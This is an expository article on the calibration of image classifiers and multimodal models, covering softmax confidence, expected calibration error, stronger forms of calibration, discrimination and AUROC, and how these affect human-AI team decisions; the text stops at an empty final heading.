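# Calibration of AI predictions on a selected set of images, and its effect on joint human-AI judgement

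## Image classifiers, confidence and calibration

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "fox". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. Most also attach a number to the label, such as 84%, meant as the probability that the label is right. Calibration is how closely these numbers match how often the labels are right. It is important when a person and a classifier judge the same pictures, because someone has to decide how much weight to give the classifier's answer, often with only that number as a guide.

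### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a network produces one raw score for each category. The scores can be any size, positive or negative, and they don't add up to anything in particular. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results:

probability of category k = exp(score k) / [exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … + exp(score K)]

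Suppose a network with three categories gives a picture a score of 3 for fox, 1 for dog and 0 for cat.

| Category | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Probability if every score doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | 0.980 |
| Dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | 0.018 |
| Cat | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | 0.002 |

The network's answer is "fox". Its confidence, the probability it gives to the answer it ranks first, is 84%.

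Doubling the scores, as in the last column, leaves the order of the categories unchanged, so the answer is still "fox", but confidence rises to 98%. Two networks could therefore give identical answers to every picture, with identical accuracy, and still differ widely in confidence. Softmax guarantees that the numbers are positive and sum to one, but not that 84% corresponds to any real frequency.

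### What calibration means

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. In symbols, for every level of confidence c,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

In words: among all the pictures on which the model's confidence is c, the share of right answers is also c.

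Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, not of a single one. If a network answers "fox" with 84% confidence and the animal is a dog, the confidence may still be well calibrated, because a calibrated model is wrong on about 16 of every 100 pictures it labels with that confidence. Testing the 84% therefore requires pooling many such answers. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of sorting cases into groups, with finer sorting giving a stronger form of the property.

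The P in the formula must also be defined over a set of images. In theory that set is the population, the larger body of images from which a test draws its pictures or on which people will use the model. Participants in an experiment can't be shown the whole population, so they see a selected set of perhaps 100 images, often chosen so that every category appears equally often. On a selected set, P is just a proportion of those images, so it depends on which images were chosen.

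A model's measured accuracy can depend on the mix of cases in the test. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 photographs and case notes from 200 patients, 50 for each of four blistering diseases of the mouth. It named the right disease in 92.0% of cases. The researchers then reweighted the results to represent a hypothetical clinic where a disease the model always recognised made up 45% of cases and the one it most often missed made up 5%. Accuracy rose to 96.8%, although the model's answers were the same. A change of mix like this also changes calibration, unless average confidence rises by the same amount.

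A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its share of correct answers, for example when it gives 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. It is underconfident when its confidence falls below that share. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a clinic, a wrong answer given with high confidence may escape human review, while low confidence in right answers undermines trust and the sorting of urgent cases from routine ones.

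Over-reliance and under-reliance describe how a person uses the model, not how well the model is calibrated. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Someone who accepts every answer from a perfectly calibrated model still over-relies on it whenever it is wrong.

### Why training for accuracy is not enough

Training adjusts a network to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct label. In theory, this should produce calibrated probabilities. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that such penalties are lowest when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but this is guaranteed only with infinite data. Real training sets are finite, and a network can fit them too closely.

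The fox picture shows how that goes wrong. If the animal is a fox, the penalty is −ln 0.844, or 0.17. Doubling the scores cuts it to 0.02, so training can lower the penalty by inflating confidence in an answer that was already right. If the animal is really a dog, the same doubling raises the penalty from 2.17 to 4.02, which should limit the inflation. But a large network eventually classifies almost every training picture correctly, so very few mistakes remain to limit it. The network then makes more mistakes on new pictures, and its confidence in those wrong answers is inflated too.

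Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network to sort small photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, the penalty on its predicted probabilities for unseen pictures rose, while its error rate on those pictures fell from 29% to 27%. Anyone choosing a version of the network by accuracy would have kept the later one, even though its probabilities were worse.

### How well calibrated image models are

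Most studies report expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An ECE of 0.05 means an average gap of five percentage points. Each gap is an absolute value, so ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

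In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared a 110-layer network with a much older five-layer design. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the newer network was more accurate but far too confident. Deeper and wider networks also tended to have higher expected calibration error (ECE), though the researchers did not claim that depth or width caused it. The worry at the time was that calibration would keep getting worse as classifiers improved.

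Four years later Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models and found no such trend among the newest. Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were more accurate and better calibrated than earlier networks. The amount of training data didn't explain the difference. In one family of models, increasing the training set from 1.3 million to 300 million images raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration.

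Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three newer designs and three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs in a thousand categories. The newer ones were underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, classified 86.2% of pictures correctly with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one fitted number, reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. The study covered only six models and could not separate the effects of design, training data and training method. The pattern also did not hold on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks (which build up a picture from small local patterns) were better calibrated than transformers, whatever their generation.

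Changes made to a model after its main training can affect its calibration as much as its design does. CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, can classify an image by matching it to category names. Several methods adjust CLIP further to fit the pictures it is classifying. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026), one such method raised CLIP's average accuracy on four variants of ImageNet from 57.2% to 63.2%, but also raised its ECE from 0.050 to 0.285. With another version of CLIP, several of these methods concentrated probability on fewer categories, much as doubling the scores does in the fox example.

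Sharifdeen and colleagues found something similar in retinal photographs. They kept the underlying model and the data fixed and varied only how they tuned the text prompts that represent the categories. Average ECE ranged from about 0.04 to about 0.23. Across their more than 1,600 experiments on medical images, higher accuracy did not generally come with better or worse calibration.

### Models that state their confidence in words

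Many people now show pictures to general multimodal models, chatbots that accept images as well as text, and it is less obvious what "confidence" means for these models. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to estimate it: reading the probabilities of the words in the answer, where the developer exposes them; asking the same question many times (20 in the paper) and counting how often the same answer comes back; or asking the model to state a percentage. The third takes the least effort and works with any chatbot, but the stated percentage is generated text and may reflect instruction-following more than any real uncertainty.

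Byun and colleagues used the repeated-question method to test eight open models on questions about medical scans. All eight were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. The largest model in the Qwen3-VL family was right 65.1% of the time, with an average confidence of 95.4%. The smallest model in that family had a similar gap of about 30 points, so the larger size did not reduce overconfidence. Asking the models to reason step by step helped little or not at all.

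The percentages that models state as their confidence are well calibrated in some cases and poorly calibrated in others. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on college-level questions about images. GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.321, while o3, which was trained to use images within its reasoning, had an ECE of 0.047. On a set of visual mathematics problems, however, o3's ECE rose to 0.242. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests language models rather than image classifiers, ECE ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a human tester did better than all of the models.

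The choice of questions can affect calibration more than the choice of model. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen3-VL model on ten benchmarks. Its ECE was 0.022 on questions about everyday photographs and 0.794 on a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. Extra training aimed at calibration cut the average ECE across the ten benchmarks from 0.432 to 0.116. But when the researchers blocked the retrained model's access to its own written reasoning before it stated its confidence as a percentage, that percentage rose on eight of the ten benchmarks. They argue that a model could reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without checking the answer at hand. Such a model would still meet the definition of calibration, which applies to groups of predictions, but its confidence in its answer about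 a single picture would mean less than a user might assume.

In tests on small sets of medical images, AI models have been both overconfident and underconfident. Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues (2026), in *From ABCD to AI*, tested GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 on 100 hand-picked photographs of skin lesions, half of them malignant. The models were right on 65% to 71% of the photographs, but their average stated confidence was between 75% and 86%. Gemini 3 was almost as confident when wrong as when right. Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident in the test on mouth diseases by Abou-Bakr and colleagues. It labelled 94 of its 200 answers "moderate" confidence, defined as 50% to 79%, but 92 of those 94 were correct. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.251. Gemini Pro 3 was less accurate, at 86%, but much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.083.

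A model's reputation, size and accuracy are poor guides to whether it is overconfident on a particular set of images. Anyone who wants to know has to measure its overconfidence on those images.

### Three ways of joining a person and a model

People usually pair a human with a classifier in the hope of complementarity, meaning that the two together do better than either alone. If a person is right on 80% of images and the model on 85%, a pair that reaches 83% falls short of this demanding standard, because it does better than the person but worse than the model.

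Nalisnick and colleagues sort the arrangements into three basic types. In assistance, the person sees the model's answer, often with its confidence, and makes the final decision, as when a radiologist consults image-analysis software. Any harm from miscalibration then comes through the person's judgement. The person may trust a high confidence score too much, or may ignore the scores altogether.

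In combination, a formula merges the person's label with the model's output, and neither alone determines the result. Astronomers have identified images of supernovae by merging volunteers' classifications with those of a neural network. When the formula uses the model's probabilities, a distorted probability affects the result without anyone having a chance to question it first.

In delegation, either the AI or a human judges each image. On online platforms, for example, software removes plainly forbidden material and moderators judge the doubtful cases. The choice often depends on the AI's confidence. *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy* (Prat, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 gave each image from inside the bladder a probability of cancer. The rule kept the model's answer if that probability was at least 85% or at most 5%,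 and otherwise set the image aside for a human. GPT-5 was right 98.1% of the time on the 62% of images for which the rule kept its answer, compared with 86.7% on all the images. The 98.1% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers tuned the two thresholds on a fifth of the same images. No urologist judged the images that the rule set aside.

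## What calibration on a set of images tells a user and what it leaves out

The simplest check of calibration compares a model's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues made this check for an experiment in which people and a classifier divided pictures between them. They ran 100 ImageNet pictures of everyday objects and animals through Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet's thousand categories. Its confidence averaged 0.769, and it classified 77 of the 100 correctly. The researchers offered these two numbers as evidence that the network could assess its own certainty, and credited it with "a very high level of metaknowledge". They use "metaknowledge" to mean knowing what you know, so a person with plenty of it can tell which of their own answers are right.

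Mean confidence and accuracy match to within a tenth of a percentage point, though with only 100 pictures, luck alone could move accuracy by several points. The match establishes average calibration, meaning that mean confidence over a set equals the share of correct answers in it. The technical literature calls this property "accuracy in expectation" (for example, *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, 2025). It helps a user estimate roughly how many of the 100 answers are right, but is much less useful for deciding whether to accept the answer on one particular picture.

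### How matching averages can mislead

Suppose a model gives 50 of the 100 pictures a confidence of 0.95 and the other 50 a confidence of 0.59, with these results:

| Confidence | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 84% | 11 points overconfident |
| 0.59 | 50 | 35 | 70% | 11 points underconfident |
| Mean 0.77 | 100 | 77 | 77% | none |

Mean confidence equals accuracy over the whole set, but confidence is off by 11 points in each half, too high in one and too low in the other. These gaps cancel in the mean. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gaps, so here it is 0.11.

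A person who took these confidence scores at face value would trust the model too much at 0.95 and too little at 0.59. At 0.95, they would expect one error in 20, but the model makes about one in six. At 0.59, someone who is right on 65% of such pictures would overrule the model and lose five points of accuracy, because the model is right on 70% of them.

Any rule that acts on individual scores has the same problem. In the experiment by Fügener and colleagues, the network handed a picture to a human whenever its confidence fell below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. If the scores had been like those in the table, the network would have handed over every picture in the 0.59 group. The expected gain from the scores would have been about 13 points on those pictures, but the real gain would have been under two, assuming people did as well on them as on the rest. Comparing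 two averages can't rule out such a gap.

### Stronger forms of calibration

To put stronger and weaker forms of calibration on one scale, Nalisnick and colleagues give their definition by groups an exact form. First choose a grouping function, a rule that assigns every picture to a group. The model is calibrated with respect to that rule if

probability the model gives label y for a picture = share of pictures with label y in that picture's group

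With the finest grouping, every picture is its own group, and the model would have to give the true probability of every label for every picture. The coarsest grouping puts all the pictures together, so the model must give them all the same probabilities, equal to the overall shares of the categories. Average calibration is weaker still, because it lets confidence vary from picture to picture as long as the mean is correct.

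Between the extremes are the forms that researchers use in practice. Each answers a different question that a user might have.

| Form | Pictures in the same group | The user's question |
|---|---|---|
| Average | All of them | How many of these answers will be right? |
| Confidence | Those with the same confidence | When the model shows 80%, how often is it right? |
| Top-label | Those with the same confidence and the same answer | When it answers "fox" with 80%, how often is it a fox? |
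| Class-wise | Those given the same probability for one category | When it gives "fox" a 10% chance, how often is it a fox? |
| Full-vector | Those with the same probabilities for every category | When it gives fox 60%, dog 30% and cat 10%, how often is it each? |
| Multicalibration | Any of the above, within each of several kinds of picture | Does 80% mean the same at night as in daylight? |

Most studies test confidence calibration. It implies average calibration, because gaps that are zero at every confidence level also average to zero. The reverse isn't true, as the 0.95 and 0.59 example shows.

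Confidence calibration ignores which answer the model gave. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, argue that this makes it hard to use for decisions, because a user always sees the answer along with the confidence. They imagine a model that shows a confidence of 0.6 for every patient. It predicts disease 1 for half of the patients and is right 20% of the time. It predicts disease 2 for the other half and is always right. Overall it is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly confidence calibrated, but its confidence is 40 percentage points too high for the first half and 40 points too low for the second.

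Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version in a real network, a ResNet-50 that sorted small photographs into ten categories. Where its confidence was between 0.5 and 0.6, its accuracy almost equalled its mean confidence of 0.545. But within that range, it was right only about 20% of the time when it named one category and about 90% of the time when it named another. Few pictures were in that range. The network gave nearly 92% of all the pictures a confidence of at least 0.9, where the discrepancies were much smaller. Even so, across four networks the calibration error was often two to three times as large when the researchers took into account which category the network named.

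**Class-wise calibration.** Some decisions turn on a category that the model did not put first. Take a photograph of a skin lesion to which a model gives an 84% chance of being a harmless mole, 12% of being melanoma and 4% of being something else. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, set out the standard rule for a yes-or-no decision with unequal costs, which is to act when the probability exceeds

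cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a melanoma is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The doctor should take the biopsy although the model's answer is "harmless mole". This works only if 12% for melanoma really means 12%. Class-wise calibration is the matching requirement: for every category k and every probability s,

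P(the picture belongs to k | the model gives k a probability of s) = s

A model can come close to confidence calibration and still fail class-wise calibration. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, used temperature scaling to recalibrate a network on the same kind of ten-category photographs. A statistical test then gave only moderate evidence against confidence calibration (p = 0.017), but very strong evidence against class-wise calibration (p < 0.0001). The probabilities for one category were off in the same direction at every level, and those for another were off in the opposite direction. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, so it cannot raise one category and lower another.

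Class-wise calibration is usually stronger than confidence calibration, and many accounts present it that way. But Silva Filho and colleagues give a counterexample with three categories and 40 items, which could be pictures.

| Pictures | Probabilities for A, B, C | Actual numbers of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 |
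| 10 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

Every column passes the class-wise check. For example, the model gives A a probability of 0.4 on 20 pictures, and 8 of them are A. But on the 20 pictures where 0.4 is the model's highest probability, its answer is right only 7 times, or 35%. The class-wise check mixes some of these with pictures where 0.4 was the second-highest probability, and the errors cancel. The model isn't even average calibrated, since its mean confidence is 0.50 and it gets 19 of the 40 right, or 47.5%. So anyone relying on the model's first answer should check confidence directly, whatever the class-wise result.

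**Full-vector calibration.** Requiring the whole list of probabilities to be right at once removes these exceptions. If q is a list of probabilities, one for each category, then for every q and every category k,

P(the picture belongs to k | the model gives the list q) = the probability of k in q

A model that satisfies this form of calibration also satisfies every form above it in the table. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that this form could be important in safety-critical work, where the right action may depend on several unlikely but serious outcomes.

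Gupta and Ramdas describe calibration of the full list of probabilities as infeasible to achieve or verify with even four or five categories. Checking it means grouping pictures that received the same list, and the number of possible lists grows quickly with the number of categories. If a model rounds its probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible lists for three categories, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. With ten categories, a set of 100 pictures would leave nearly all of the groups empty. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) adds that many practical tasks may not need such strict calibration.

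**Multicalibration.** All the forms of calibration so far pool different kinds of picture, so errors can cancel between kinds, just as they can between levels of confidence. For example, a model that gives 50 pictures a confidence of 0.70 and gets 35 right is perfectly calibrated on them overall. But if it gets 22 of the 25 daylight pictures right and 13 of the 25 night pictures, its confidence is 18 percentage points too low for daylight pictures and 18 points too high for night pictures.

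*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration to deal with this, mainly out of concern for fairness between groups of people. It requires a model to be calibrated on every subset in a chosen collection, and the subsets may overlap. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) explains a weaker version, multiaccuracy, which requires only that the averages match within each subset. Multiaccuracy therefore applies the check by Fügener and colleagues to each subset separately, and has the same weakness within each one.

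Multicalibration guarantees calibration only on the subsets chosen for it, so a model that is multicalibrated for day and night pictures may still be badly calibrated on blurred ones. One way to choose the subsets is to group pictures by the human's confidence, which leads to human-aligned calibration.

It makes sense to choose among the many forms of calibration according to the decision the user has to make. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) proposes measuring calibration error relative to a utility function, a formula for how good each outcome is for the user. For a person who sees one answer with one number and must accept or reject it, top-label calibration comes closest to the question they face. Confidence calibration is the usual substitute, because with 100 pictures and a thousand possible labels, few labels come up often enough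 to check separately.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a user decide which answers to doubt. For example, a model that gets 77 of 100 pictures right and shows a confidence of 0.77 on every one passes the test for confidence calibration, because its confidence matches its accuracy at the only level it uses. The user learns the model's overall accuracy but nothing about which 23 answers are wrong.

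Stricter forms of calibration don't necessarily solve this. Kull and colleagues point out that a model can be almost perfectly calibrated if it predicts the overall shares of the categories for every picture. On a set with ten equally common categories, it would give each category 10% every time. Such a model satisfies even full-vector calibration without using the pictures. *Scaffolding Sets* (2021) makes the same point about predictors that ignore their input.

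The opposite case is a model that shows a confidence of 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. It is poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.40, because both confidence levels are 0.4 away from the actual accuracy of their answers. Yet a user who noticed the pattern could find every mistake.

What this model has, and the constant one lacks, is discrimination: its confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, whatever numbers it uses. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, slide a threshold down from the highest confidence to the lowest. At each step, plot the share of correct answers above the threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve has a simple meaning:

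AUROC = the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half

An AUROC of 1 means that confidence perfectly separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, and 0.5 means that it separates them no better than chance. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses AUROC this way to look for errors in reading X-rays.

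In the example with confidences of 0.95 and 0.59, 77 answers are correct and 23 are wrong, which makes 1,771 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 630 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 280, and the two tie in 861. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (630 + 430.5)/1,771, or about 0.60, which is not much better than guessing.

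Medical studies often report a different AUROC, which measures how well a model separates pictures that show a disease from pictures that don't. Psychologists avoid the confusion by using the term "type 2" for the curve that separates right answers from wrong ones. The type 2 version can't detect overconfidence because it is unaffected by a general preference for high or low confidence ratings, which *Measuring metacognitive performance* describes as an advantage.

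The table compares four models, each right on 77 of 100 pictures. The last two columns split a common penalty, the Brier score, into two parts. In its simplest version, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that such a penalty is the sum of a calibration loss and a refinement loss. Refinement loss comes from giving the same probability to cases that turn out differently.

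| Confidence shown | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | Calibration loss | Refinement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on half, 0.59 on half | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.012 | 0.172 |
| The same halves, corrected to 0.84 and 0.70 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.172 |
| 0.77 on every picture | 0.77 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.177 |
| 0.6 when right, 0.4 when wrong | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.160 | 0 |

Correcting confidences of 0.95 to 0.84 and 0.59 to 0.70 removes the whole calibration loss but leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated predictions from a perfectly calibrated model and from a copy with shifted confidences. The two differ in ECE but flag errors equally well once the user adjusts the threshold to match. Temperature scaling is a slight exception when there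 are three or more categories, because it acts on all the scores behind each probability and can therefore change which of two images has the higher confidence.

Repairing discrimination is harder. If a model shows 0.77 for every image, relabelling its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones, because they all have the same score. Some methods for improving calibration make discrimination worse. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) reports this for label smoothing, which trains a network on softened targets instead of certain ones, and for mixup, which trains it on blends of two images. Both reduced overconfidence overall, but partly by lowering confidence in correct answers, so the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped more.

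The trade-off is avoidable, since the same paper describes training that improves both properties. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) also argues that suitable calibration methods can help find errors in certain tasks. But a low ECE after recalibration isn't evidence that the model's confidence scores have become better at identifying its mistakes.

Discrimination varies a good deal between models that might otherwise seem interchangeable. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers. One Vision Transformer was 99% accurate on the 47% of images it was most confident about. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 99% accuracy on its most confident answers, however few were kept. That difference could matter more than a point or two of overall accuracy to someone who wants to accept, without checking, the half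 of a model's answers it is most confident about.

By Fügener and colleagues' definition, metaknowledge is discrimination, the ability to know which answers are right. The match between the network's average confidence (0.769) and its accuracy (77 out of 100) is not evidence of this ability, because a model that shows 0.77 every time matches just as well. Their conclusion that the network has metaknowledge was probably still correct. When the network passed its low-confidence pictures to people, who were less accurate than it was overall, accuracy rose from 77% to 87%. It would have fallen if the network had chosen those pictures at random.

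*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) treats accuracy, the ranking of answers by confidence, and calibration as three separate aspects of performance. It argues that catching a classifier's errors requires the first two, and that calibration is usually a separate task. For research on people working with AI, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) recommends reporting type 2 AUROC and ECE alongside accuracy.

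### When a less accurate partner makes a better team

Psychologists studied discrimination in people, which they call metacognitive sensitivity, long before anyone measured it in classifiers. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) review ways to measure it independently of a person's general tendency towards high or low confidence. Li and Steyvers applied the idea to human-AI teams in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, where they asked how much accuracy it would be worth giving up for better discrimination.

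The framework begins with a person who is right with the same probability h on every picture, and a model whose overall accuracy is a. The model's confidence tends to be higher when its answer is right. On a log-odds scale, the confidences of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and d is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. This distance determines the AUROC, which is 0.60 when d is 0.36 and 0.90 when d is 1.81.

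The person follows the best possible rule. They accept the model's answer when its confidence implies a better than h chance of being right, and otherwise keep their own. The accuracy of the team is then

h × [a × N(r) + (1 − a) × N(r + d)] + a × [1 − N(r)]

with r = [logit(h) − logit(a)]/d − d/2. Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and N(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The first term covers the pictures on which the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers the correct answers they accept from the model.

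Putting numbers into the formula shows how a less accurate model can win. The person here is right 70% of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Share of its answers the person accepts | 94% | 63% |
| Accuracy of the accepted answers | 81% | 91% |
| Accuracy of the team | 80.2% | 83.3% |

Model A is ten percentage points more accurate than Model B, but its confidence gives the person little reason to overrule it, so the team does barely better than the model alone. With Model B, the person keeps the answers that are right 91% of the time and replaces the doubtful ones with their own. The team therefore does better with the less accurate model, which Li and Steyvers call an inversion scenario.

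The reversal can occur only if the person has something to add. Li and Steyvers (2025) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that a person who is only guessing should accept every answer the model gives. The more accurate model is then always the better partner, whatever its discrimination.

The formula also contains no term for the model's calibration. Overconfidence does not hurt this team's performance, because the framework assumes that the person knows how accurate the model is at every level of confidence. Such a person would read 0.59 in the earlier example as 70%. Real users seldom have that knowledge, and calibration matters to them because it lets them use the displayed number without correcting it. The framework also assumes that the person does equally well on pictures that are hard for the model and pictures that are easy for it. If a blurred picture is hard for both, using the person's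 answer in place of the model's uncertain one helps less than the formula predicts.

The first of the two papers tested the framework on ImageNet-16H, a collection of 1,200 photographs in 16 categories. Each photograph appears at four levels of added visual noise, which makes it harder to classify. Each person had labelled 200 pictures and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The models were 20 versions of five older networks. The researchers formed 4,000 pairs of one person and one model, which implies 200 people, although the paper elsewhere says 145. For each picture, a statistical rule compared how accurate the person and the model had been at the confidence each reported, and used the answer of whichever had been more accurate.

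The accuracy of these pairs correlated strongly with the framework's predictions (0.92). Pairs did better when either the model or the person discriminated better, after adjusting for the accuracy of both. But the estimated effect of the model's discrimination was only about half as large in the real data as in the theoretical predictions (regression coefficients of 0.07 and 0.15), perhaps partly because some pictures were hard for both partners. Nobody saw a model's answer, so the test measured what an ideal rule could extract from the two sets of judgements, not live collaboration.

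With these networks, a user may rarely have to choose between accuracy and discrimination. Li and Steyvers report in the longer paper that accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.90 across the 20 versions at the highest noise level, so the more accurate model usually had better discrimination too. The correlation may be weaker among models that differ more, since these networks were all older designs that the researchers had tuned on the same pictures.

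The longer paper adds an experiment with live advice, using moving dots instead of photographs. The 110 participants watched dots of four colours scroll past for three seconds and judged which colour was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could revise their own. The researchers set the accuracy and AUROC of five versions of the AI and gave each participant one version.

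| Accuracy of the AI | AUROC of the AI | Participants before advice | Participants after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, better discrimination raised participants' final accuracy by up to 11 points. The AI that was right only 55% of the time, about as often as the participants, helped them more than did three of the four AIs that were right 66% of the time. Each version had only 21 to 23 participants, but the differences were statistically significant. Participants did not use the advice perfectly. The formula gives about 82% for someone who starts at 53% and has the best of the five AIs, four points above what participants achieved.

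Participants also saw the correct answer after each of the 100 trials, so they could learn from experience how far to trust the AI's confidence. Many users don't get this feedback, and neither did participants in the main experiments by Fügener and colleagues. Without it, users have little besides the displayed confidence to guide them, and an AUROC of 0.99 is of limited use to someone who doesn't know whether 0.6 is high or low for that model.

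## Measuring calibration on a small fixed set

Interpreting a displayed confidence of 0.6 requires knowing how often the model is right when it shows 0.6. A fixed set of 100 images can be used to check whether the model's probabilities matched the outcomes on those images, or to estimate whether they would match on new images of the same kind. In the experiment by Fügener and colleagues, mean confidence was 0.769 and accuracy was 0.77, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point. That gap has no margin of error as a description of the 100 images, but it is only an estimate for new images, because the 100 are then a sample.

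Researchers who want to explain why a model's advice helped or hurt participants need to know how closely its confidence matched its accuracy on the images those participants saw. If they want to predict how the model will do in a clinic, they need to estimate its calibration on images beyond that set, and the set must resemble the clinic's images.

Even calibration in the first sense takes some care to measure beyond the overall average. Only a group of answers can be calibrated, and a network rarely gives two pictures the same confidence, so researchers have to group pictures with similar confidences. The result depends on how they group them.

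### The reliability diagram and ECE

The usual picture of calibration is the reliability diagram. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, describe the standard construction, which for a classifier's confidence goes as follows:

1. For each picture, record the model's confidence and whether its answer was right.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, and put each picture in the bin that contains its confidence.
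3. In each bin, compute the mean confidence and the share of right answers.
4. Plot accuracy against confidence, and draw the diagonal where the two are equal.

Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. Lane advises plotting each point at the mean confidence of its bin rather than at the bin's midpoint, which can mislead when the pictures cluster at one end of the bin.

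ECE reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of pictures in bin b and n is the total. Take the earlier example, in which the model is right on 42 of 50 pictures at a confidence of 0.95 and on 35 of 50 at 0.59. With one bin for each confidence,

ECE = 0.5 × |0.84 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.59| = 0.055 + 0.055 = 0.11

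Merging the bins into one gives an accuracy of 0.77, a mean confidence of 0.77, and an ECE of zero. An ordinary choice of two equal-width bins, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, has the same effect, because all 100 pictures fall in the upper one. Giving every picture its own bin raises ECE to 0.33, because each answer is then compared with its own confidence.

On a given set of pictures, splitting a bin can raise ECE but never lowers it, so an ECE means little without the binning rule. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) report in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* that the most popular choice is 15 bins of equal width. With 100 pictures, that leaves an average of fewer than seven per bin.

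### How much is luck

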